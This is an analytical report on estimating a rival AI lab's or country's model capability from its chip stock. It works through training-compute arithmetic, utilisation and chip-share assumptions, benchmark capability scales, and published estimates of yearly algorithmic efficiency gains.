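# Estimating a rival's AI capability from its chips: how training efficiency differs between labs and countries

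## Why analysts reason from chips to capability, and the terms they need

To judge how capable a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) is, analysts often start by counting its chips, then estimate the best model it could have built with them. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months, so a company or country with few of them is limited in what it can train. Officials reason this way when they decide which chips a competitor may buy, and forecasters do so when they predict who will lead the field in two years. Analysts need this inference only for models that a lab keeps to itself or has not trained yet, because anyone can test a released model.

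The reasoning looks shaky in the comparison that gets the most attention, between the United States and China. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), put American compute (computing power) at roughly seven times China's, and the lead of American labs at six to nine months. Other estimates are close. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) puts the compute ratio at six or seven in 2027, or twelve if Washington enforces strict controls. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

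Seven times the hardware seems like a lot for a lead of about half a year. Chinese labs may get more out of each chip, or they may learn from American models. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that US federal agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts thought this was only part of the explanation. It may also be that a sevenfold hardware advantage was never enough to produce a much longer lead, which takes some arithmetic to see.

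### Why start from the chips

A lab's compute strongly affects what it can build. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told TIME that compute is "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress". The group's *Why America Wins* bases its case for a lasting American lead almost entirely on compute. Even so, the group's scenario has China only three to six months behind through 2028.

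Chips are also hard to hide. Someone has to buy them, ship them, house them and supply them with electricity, and each of those steps leaves records. This holds to a surprising degree even for chips that a rival is not supposed to have. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, counted more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. And Liu, in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*, described how an Israeli security firm, Lava, found 32 of the same banned chips through monitoring systems linked to the network of China Telecom. Thirty-two chips are irrelevant to training a leading model, but it is telling that an outside firm could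 find so few. (The same reports are a warning that official export figures undercount what China has.)

Training methods leave much less evidence than chips do. A better way of filtering training data might amount to a few pages of code and some know-how. No customs office records it, an engineer can take it to a new employer, and the lab that found it has a commercial reason to keep it secret. Lennart Heim, who researches AI and compute, told TIME that for judging progress, "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have." An analyst can therefore measure a rival's chips fairly well but has to infer its methods.

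### Measuring the input and the output

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a chip. An Nvidia H100, the data-centre chip that analysts often use as a yardstick, can perform about $10^{15}$ of them per second at the precision common in training. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run that produces a given model, leaving out experiments and failed attempts. For the models behind today's chatbots, a rule of thumb gives it from two numbers:

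$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes a multiplication and an addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about 4 more. In models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A single H100 at full speed would need about 1,200 years for that.

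The output is harder to measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions. Any one benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. The early language model GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, so FrontierMath cannot separate them. The strongest models all score near 100% on an easy benchmark, so it cannot separate them either.

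Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by stitching many benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. The researchers then fitted all the capabilities and difficulties at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models share at least some benchmarks, two models with none in common still end up on the same scale.

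The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a continually updated version of this scale, with scores converted to numbers that are easier to read. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. It leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, for example, is about eight points. In Epoch AI's table for the summer of 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 scores 157 and Claude Fable 5, from the American lab Anthropic, scores 162. Their 90% confidence intervals barely overlap.

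A single capability score hides differences between a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models scored higher on a coding benchmark, and lower on one that involves images, than their overall capability predicted. Developers can also train towards well-known benchmarks, which inflates their models' scores. An analyst worried about one ability in a rival's model, such as finding flaws in software, should treat an ECI estimate as a rough guide.

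### Scaling laws and the two stages of training

A scaling law describes how performance changes with compute. For a fixed recipe of algorithms and data, capability rises by a roughly equal step each time training compute multiplies by the same factor. For example, Meta built the models in its first LLaMA family in much the same way at different sizes. The largest took about 14 times the training compute of the smallest and scores about 14 ECI points higher (110 against 96). The size of the step for a given factor is much less settled. In the later Llama 3.1 family, a gain of about 14 points from the smallest model to the largest took some fifty times the compute. Part of this difference may not be real, because the scores of small, old models are noisy.

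Developers train models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training then adapts the model for tasks. A growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure adjusts it according to how well each attempt scores. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 less than a month later. It made R1 by applying further post-training, much of it RL, to the same base model. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133 and R1 at 140. Some of the gain comes from R1 reasoning at greater length on each query, which uses compute that the training total doesn't include.

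### One equation for capability

Ho and colleagues write the scaling relationship as

$$C = k \log F + b$$

with $F$ for training compute and a natural logarithm. The slope $k$ is how much capability an increase in compute buys, and they estimate it from families of models that share a recipe. Everything else that makes one model better than another goes into $b$. If better methods raise $b$ by $\Delta b$, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $\exp(\Delta b / k)$.

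It is easier to reason about methods if they are in the same currency as chips. Call $E$ the efficiency factor: how many times less training compute a lab's methods need than some reference recipe to reach the same capability. Then $b$ is just $k \log E$ plus a constant, and the equation becomes

$$C = k \log (E \times F) + \text{constant}$$

Epoch AI and others call the product $E \times F$ effective compute. Better data raises $E$, just as better algorithms do. In one of Epoch AI's examples, OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) and the small model gpt-oss-20b (2025) with the same amount of compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU.

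Suppose lab A trains with $10^{26}$ FLOP and its methods are the reference. Three other labs each have a tenth of that compute and differ only in efficiency. The capability column uses $k = 0.168$, the average Ho and colleagues found across three Llama families.

| Lab | Training compute (FLOP) | Efficiency factor | Effective compute (FLOP) | Capability relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10^{26}$ | 1 | $10^{26}$ | 0 |
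| B | $10^{25}$ | 10 | $10^{26}$ | 0 |
| C | $10^{25}$ | 3 | $3 \times 10^{25}$ | −0.20 (about 5 ECI points lower) |
| D | $10^{25}$ | 1 | $10^{25}$ | −0.39 (about 9 ECI points lower) |

Lab B draws level with A because ten times the efficiency exactly cancels a tenth of the compute. (The ECI figures are a conversion: the two models that anchor the index are 20 points apart on it and 0.84 units apart in the original study, so one unit is about 24 points.)

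Lab D has no advantage in methods, yet it ends up only about 9 points behind. The same arithmetic makes the American lead much less puzzling. With equal methods, a sevenfold gap in training compute amounts to about 8 ECI points, and the best models have been gaining 14 points a year, so the side with less compute should trail by about seven months. Using the lowest and highest values of $k$ from the three Llama families gives five to eight months. The close match with the observed lag might be luck, because a national stock of chips is not the same as the compute in one training run, and these values of $k$ come from older Meta models trained with little reinforcement learning. Still, the American lead alone is weak evidence that Chinese labs are unusually efficient.

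The logarithm also makes this kind of estimate feasible. An analyst who is wrong about a rival's training compute by a factor of two is wrong about its capability by around 3 ECI points, or two to three months of progress. Inferring compute from capability is much less precise. The 90% interval on Kimi K3's score is 5 points wide, which corresponds to a three- to fourfold range in effective compute even if $k$ is known exactly.

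Two assumptions in the equation are questionable. The first is that $k$ is the same for every lab, so that an efficiency factor of 3 is worth the same in a small run as in a huge one. Ho and colleagues did not have the data to test this in detail. The second is that a lab can carry $E$ over to its next, bigger run. This fails for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute. That is a nominal efficiency factor of around thirty, but the gain depends on the teacher already existing and would not have helped anyone build a model better than the teacher.

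### From a chip count to an estimate

To use the equation on a rival, an analyst needs $F$ and $E$, and a chip count supplies neither directly. These are the things to settle along the way:

1. How much of the hardware goes into one training run. This depends on the share of chips the lab sets aside for the run, how long the run lasts, and utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that does useful work. Together they turn a stock of chips into $F$.
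2. The date of the run. Methods across the whole field improve fast enough to cut the compute needed for a given capability several-fold each year, so the same $F$ buys more in 2026 than it did in 2024.
3. The size of the run, since some methods save proportionally more compute in large runs than in small ones.
4. How this lab's methods compare with those of others at the same date. That depends partly on how quickly a good idea leaks out or gets copied. It is also where an outsider usually has the least to go on.
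5. How much of the capability comes from reinforcement learning and from inference-time compute, the compute a model uses when someone runs it. Published figures for training compute often cover the first poorly and leave out the second altogether.

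## From a chip count to the compute in one training run

The compute in one training run is the product of five numbers:

$$F = N \times P \times s \times u \times T$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips the lab can use, $P$ the peak FLOP per second of each chip, $s$ the share of those chips used in the run, $u$ the utilisation, and $T$ the duration in seconds. An analyst with a chip count has $N$ and can look up $P$, but has to estimate $s$, $u$ and $T$, of which $s$ is by far the least certain.

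The compute used in the largest training runs has grown a little over fourfold a year since 2018. Epoch AI traced this to growth in the number of chips per run (1.7 times a year), the length of runs (1.5 times) and the speed of chips (1.4 times). Chip utilisation grew by a factor of only about 1.1 a year across the 22 models with utilisation data.

### Chips and their peak speed

Analysts usually state a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. The relevant stock is the chips a lab uses, which can be very different from the chips it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Google owned roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but much of that served cloud customers and advertising. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users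 explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's AI lab, DeepMind, used 1.6 million, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million.

Even the better chip counts have a sizeable margin of error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that OpenAI disclosed among chip types, according to what Nvidia was selling at the time. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with an interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave 1.64 million. Counts based on sales also need correcting because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, only 16 million of them were running by then, and if it takes two quarters, only 12 million were.

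A chip's peak speed depends on its number format, which is how many bits it uses to store each number. With fewer bits, it does more calculations per second but less precisely. The H100's $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is its 16-bit peak, and its 8-bit peak is twice that. Epoch AI defines its H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed. This makes no difference for recent Nvidia chips. A GB200, for example, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in either format. But a chip that gains little from 8-bit arithmetic will look weaker in this unit than it is for 16-bit training.

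In practice, halving the bits less than doubles training speed. On small machines, *LLMQ* (2025) measured a gain of about 50% for sufficiently large models, because parts of the calculation stayed in 16-bit and other overheads remained. Developers also mix formats within a run. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) had to compute an effective peak for a month-long run on 6,144 chips that used 16-, 8- and 4-bit arithmetic. It took the harmonic mean of the peaks, weighted by the share of operations done in each format. By this method, an H100 doing 80% of its operations in 8-bit and 20% in 16-bit would have an effective peak of about $1.65 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second.

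An outsider rarely knows the mix of number formats used in a run, so it is simpler to use the 16-bit peak for $P$ throughout and count any gain from smaller formats as higher utilisation. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does this even for 4-bit training. Multiplying an 8-bit peak by a utilisation measured against the 16-bit peak wrongly doubles the answer.

### Utilisation

Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they wait for data, either from their own memory or from other chips, and they wait more as a run grows. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 57% utilisation for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips and 52% for a 13-billion-parameter model on sixteen, and advises developers to aim for more than 40%. On a cluster of 512 chips, scattering a job at random across the network can also slow it two- to threefold.

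A chip's interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, can matter as much as its arithmetic speed. The H800, which Nvidia made for China under American export rules, has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data between chips more slowly. A count in H100-equivalents treats the two as identical. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) allows for this in its estimates of training costs at two Chinese companies by assuming utilisation of only 15–35% in pre-training and less in reinforcement learning.

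Utilisation can also be low on unrestricted chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, reports that pre-training reached 21% of the 16-bit peak when running smoothly, and 18% including restarts. Beam activates only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, and such models tend to spend more time moving data relative to calculating. Since many leading models now have this design, 35% might be a generous central guess.

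### The share of the chips

The best evidence on the share of compute that goes to final training runs comes from company accounts. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on these runs, meaning those that produced released models, with their total spending on compute for research and development (R&D).

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
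|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each spending period with the models the company released in a window starting one quarter later. They estimated each model's training FLOP, converted this to chip-hours using an assumed utilisation, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. To get error ranges, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different draws of the uncertain inputs.

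The ranges are wide. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and it may have cost $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is probably too low, because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing them. The OpenAI figure relies on press reports of investor documents from September 2024, which projected the last quarter of the year, and on Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over two years.

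The other 77–90% of R&D spending pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, tests of ideas before a lab commits to them, and models that are never released. A company that follows the leaders should need less of this, since it can copy what worked. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that explanation, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

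R&D uses only part of a lab's compute. The rest serves users, and at OpenAI that share has been growing. In 2024 the company spent about $1.8 billion on serving its models and $5 billion on R&D. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the split was roughly even in 2025. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown.

Total spending has since risen so much that the 2025 splits may be out of date. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, put Anthropic's compute costs at $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives nearly $10 billion for the third. Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly over the same period, so serving users may well take a larger share than the 40% it took in 2025.

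The share $s$ is the fraction of chips that one run occupies while it lasts, so the 10% or so from the OpenAI row can't be used for it. The spending figures cover all of a company's final runs over a whole year. A run on 10% of the chips for 90 days takes up 2.5% of a year's chip time. If half of the year's chip time goes to R&D, the run accounts for 5% of R&D compute.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, shows how far apart these numbers can be. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. OpenAI's fleet grew that year from about 103,000 H100-equivalents to 386,000, so it probably had around 200,000 at the midpoint. That would put the run at between a fifth and a half of the fleet, even though all of OpenAI's final runs together took under a tenth of R&D spending. (Epoch AI's estimate from cloud bills implies a larger fleet, and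 so a somewhat smaller share.)

The share has probably fallen since then because fleets have grown so much. The same 100,000 chips would have been about 6% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The date of the count also matters when fleets grow this fast. If a fleet quadruples every year, a count taken six months after a run is double what the lab had during the run.

### Duration

Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, a little slower than in its longer series. This growth has an economic limit because a lab that starts later can use better chips and methods. Beyond some length of run, a lab would get a stronger model by waiting and training for less time. Epoch AI estimated that length at 8.6 months (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2) and expected leading labs to reach it around 2027. Competition to release models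 may keep most runs well short of it.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a rival has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, each with a 16-bit peak of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Take 10% of them in the run, 35% utilisation and 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

$$10^6 \times 10^{15} \times 0.10 \times 0.35 \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is about seven times the training compute of Llama 3.1-405B. The run would occupy 100,000 H100-equivalents, the top of the range for GPT-4.5.

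| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips in the run | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Utilisation | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Duration | 60 days | 90 days | 150 days |
| Training compute (FLOP) | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{27}$ |

Even if the number of chips is known exactly, the high estimate is about 45 times the low one. That somewhat overstates the spread, because all three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once. If the errors are independent and each range is about equally likely to contain the true value, the combined range narrows to roughly $7 \times 10^{25}$ to $9 \times 10^{26}$, a factor of 13. The share of chips accounts for about four-fifths of the remaining uncertainty (measured as variance on a log scale), so evidence about how a lab divides its chips is much more useful than a better estimate of utilisation.

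The high end is demanding but possible. Using 30% of the chips for 150 days takes 12% of a year's chip time, or a quarter of R&D compute if R&D gets half the total. That is slightly more than MiniMax's share for all of its final runs combined. The low end of the utilisation range may be too high, since Reflection's measured 18% is below it. Using 18% in the central case cuts the result to $1.4 \times 10^{26}$.

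### If a state pools its labs' chips

Analysts often have a chip count for a whole country rather than for a single lab. Unless the country pools its chips, that count is the wrong number to put into the formula. Epoch AI estimates that the world's five best-resourced AI developers together used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025, with the rest spread across smaller developers, cloud customers, recommendation systems and other uses.

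*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) models how much of a year's training compute goes to the largest run. In its data, that run used 46% of the training compute of all notable released models in 2020 (GPT-3) and 15% in 2022 (Google's Minerva). The paper's retrospective estimates let this share vary between 5% and 50%. At 50%, at most two developers could carry out a run of that size, while at 5% up to twenty could.

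A government that took control of its labs' chips would change several terms at once. If the million H100-equivalents were split evenly among five labs, each would have 200,000, and with the central values its run would use about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Pooling the chips would multiply $N$ by five. The government could also raise the share, say to 30%, by shutting down consumer services and ending duplicated experiments. Together these changes would make the run 15 times as large.

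Lower utilisation would offset some of this gain. The labs' chips sit in different buildings, perhaps hundreds of kilometres apart, and may come from different makers. Forlini reported that Anthropic, which uses Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, told investors that the software for assigning jobs to them took years of significant investment. Making different chips all work on one model is harder than assigning them separate jobs. If utilisation fell from 35% to 25%, the pooled run would be about 11 times the size of a single lab's. Using the slope from the Llama models, that would add 9 or 10 ECI points, or about eight months of recent progress at the frontier. The state would also give up research compute that its next model might need.

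### The largest run a chip count allows

A chip count sets a ceiling on the compute in one training run. If the rival used all one million of its H100-equivalents for nine months at 45% utilisation, the run would come to about $10^{28}$ FLOP. Under the same assumptions, a lab with 20,000 could reach at most about $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so an analyst can reject a rumour that it has trained a model with $10^{27}$. The ceiling holds only if the count includes smuggled chips and any that the lab rents abroad.

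Labs can use far less compute in a training run than their chips could supply. Reflection had 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Beam's reinforcement learning. In nine months at 45% utilisation, those chips could do nearly $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Beam's pre-training took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or around 1% of that, based on its 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens.

A lab's largest training run may not grow when its stock of chips does. OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, because OpenAI had shifted effort to reinforcement learning. An analyst who had scaled up GPT-4.5's run in proportion to OpenAI's stock of chips would have overestimated GPT-5's by a factor of three or more. Analysts need evidence about particular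 sites to find out whether a very large run took place. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, to estimate how many chips OpenAI could have used together.

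## Adjusting for the date: how fast training efficiency improves across the field

A run of $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP produces a much stronger model today than it would have in 2024. To allow for this, an analyst compares the rival's run with a reference model: an earlier one whose training compute and capability are public. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a lab with typical methods that releases its model $t$ years after the reference model has an efficiency factor of

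$$E = g^{\,t}$$

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of $g$ ranging from 3 to 60. With the slope $k = 0.168$ from the Llama models, a year of progress adds about 4 ECI points at the low end and 16 at the high end. Sixteen points is more than the best models have been gaining each year from methods and compute together.

Researchers can't observe $g$ directly, so they measure how much capability has risen, estimate how much of the rise extra compute explains, and credit the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity growth, as the growth in output that growth in inputs doesn't explain. Researchers who misjudge how much compute contributes will therefore also misjudge how fast methods improve, and this is the source of much of the disagreement between studies.

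### Fitting capability to compute and date

One way to estimate $g$ is to write an equation that links capability, compute and date, then fit it to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured capability by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token in a standard set of texts. For a fixed recipe, loss $L$ falls as the number of parameters $n$ and the number of training tokens $d$ grow:

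$$L = \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{d^{\beta}}$$

The researchers assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data. They replaced $n$ with $n e^{r_n t}$ and $d$ with $d e^{r_d t}$, so that a newer model performs as if it were larger and had trained on more text. Because training compute is about $6nd$, the two rates add up:

$$\log g = r_n + r_d$$

The fitted parameters imply $r_n \approx 0.06$ and $r_d \approx 0.90$, so $g \approx e^{0.96} \approx 2.6$. Only the sum of the two rates is reliable, because small changes in the fit shift the gain between parameters and data. The headline estimate is that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, which is the median over many resampled versions of the data. This is a gain of 2.7× a year, which later writers usually round to 3×. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year.

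This interval is probably too narrow, because it was calculated on the assumption that the equation has the right form. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that predicted best have a combined interval of roughly 1.6× to 250× a year. Epoch AI later recalculated the main interval with updated data and got 1.5× to 64×. The study also leaves out post-training. Its numbers are still widely used, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year based on the study, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) uses the 8.4-month halving time as an input.

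The 2025 study behind the ECI, also by Ho and colleagues, covers newer models and picks up some of the gains from post-training. With $k$ measured within each Llama family, the researchers calculated $b$ in $C = k \log F + b$ for the models at the frontier of capability. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ a year, then $g = \exp(\Delta b / k)$. The original LLaMA family has $k = 0.18$ and a yearly rise of 0.30, so

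$$g = \exp(0.30 / 0.18) \approx 5.3$$

The answer depends heavily on which family supplies $k$:

| Family used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Yearly rise in $b$ | $g$ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) |

(The inputs are rounded, so the last row does not reproduce exactly.) With the average $k$, the central estimate is 6× a year.

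The estimate of how fast training methods improve depends heavily on $k$. The best models gained about 0.55 capability units a year. If $k$ is 0.18, that gain takes about 21 times more effective compute each year. Training compute grew a little over fourfold a year, so better methods account for the remaining factor of about 5. If $k$ is 0.12, the same gain takes almost 100 times more effective compute, and better methods account for a factor of more than 20.

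An analyst should therefore take $k$ and $g$ from the same fit. Across the three pairs in the table, $g$ varies fivefold, but each pair implies that better methods add 6 to 10 ECI points a year at fixed compute. Combining LLaMA 2's $k$ with Llama 3.1's $g$ would give 14 points a year from methods alone, as much as the best models gained from methods and compute together.

Other reasonable analyses of much the same data give estimates from under 3× to 20×. Estimating $k$ from all models, regardless of recipe, gives 2.7×. This is probably too low, because models with more compute tend to be newer and use better training methods, and some of the gain from those methods is counted as an effect of compute. A regression of capability on compute and date gives 20× (95% interval 7× to 40×). But compute and date are closely correlated, so the regression can't separate their effects well.

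Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, it rose roughly in proportion to training compute to the power 0.45. At that exponent, doubling every seven months requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, which leaves an estimated 3.5× a year for better methods, with a 95% interval of 2× to 37×. Time horizon is closer to useful work than loss is, but the exponent comes from only two model families.

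### Lines on a graph

Another method avoids having to say what compute buys:

1. Choose a capability level.
2. Find the first model that reached it, and note its training compute and release date.
3. Add every later model that reached the level with less compute than all the models before it.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against date and fit a straight line. Its slope gives $g$.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this the "lines on a graph" approach. Ho and colleagues used it in 2024 to check their main result. The compute needed to reach GPT-2's level fell by about 4× a year, compared with 3.3× for Gopher, a later model, and 1.7× for Megatron-LM. In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues drew lines for ten levels and got rates from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of 10×.

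Aaron Scher made the fullest use of the method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For models released from 2023 to 2025, Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median improvement in training efficiency across capability levels was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was 57×.

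The gap between those two figures comes largely from one capability level, where the compute required fell by 30,000× a year. At the other eight levels in the average, it fell by between 9× and 210× a year. The first model to reach the outlying level was xAI's Grok 3, which was trained with an unusually large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. A week is too short for the field's methods to have plausibly improved tenfold.

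Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both trained with a lot of compute. The average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The line at the troublesome level was still extremely steep, and dropping that level entirely would bring the average down to about 25×. The median is the safer figure to quote, and it is close to Scher's overall judgement of 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

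Estimating the rate of improvement from two models released close together can give absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million, in a year.

Two other weaknesses affect every line of this kind. The method keeps only the models with the lowest compute, so underestimating one model's compute can set the whole trend. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because it used wrong compute figures for two models. Missing data can also distort the starting point. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but it isn't on the graph because there was no good estimate of its training compute.

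Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about $8.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher with about $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is about 11 times less and equivalent to a reduction of at least 47× per year. The newer model used about seven times as many tokens to answer the same questions, so some of its advantage came from compute at the time of use. But the two models also performed about equally without post-training, which suggests that a large part of the saving in training compute was real. The comparison covers only one lab over less than a year.

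### Weighing the estimates

| Study | Evidence | Method | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | Statistical fit | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, updated) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores and training compute | Statistical fit, with $k$ from model families | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| | | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
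| | | Lines on a graph | 10× | 2× to 400× across levels |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR time horizons | Statistical fit, with the effect of compute from model families | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Intelligence Index scores, 2023–2025 | Lines on a graph | 16× (median) or 57× (average) | 2× to 30,000× across levels |

In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed this evidence and estimated the rate at around 10× a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He called the evidence shoddy and his estimate a best guess. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's work on the subject, contains no newer estimate of the yearly rate.

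The studies are less independent than they appear in the table. Several rely on Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and both 2025 statistical fits use the Llama 3.1 family. They all find that methods improve several-fold a year, which is good evidence against a rate close to 1× but much weaker evidence for any particular figure.

Later work has mostly produced lower numbers, partly because it measures narrower things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimated about 1.6× a year from experiments that held data and model size fixed. This leaves out better training data, which Anson Ho thinks accounts for much of the total gain. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a gain of only 7.5× over its whole study period to progress shared across the field, which would be 2.7× a year even if that period were only two years. However,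 it counts the advantages of particular developers separately, whereas a trend line would include them.

The price of running models provides a looser check, because it can fall at a different rate from the cost of training them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked only at models that anyone can download and host, where competition should keep prices near cost, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That left a fall of about 3× a year.

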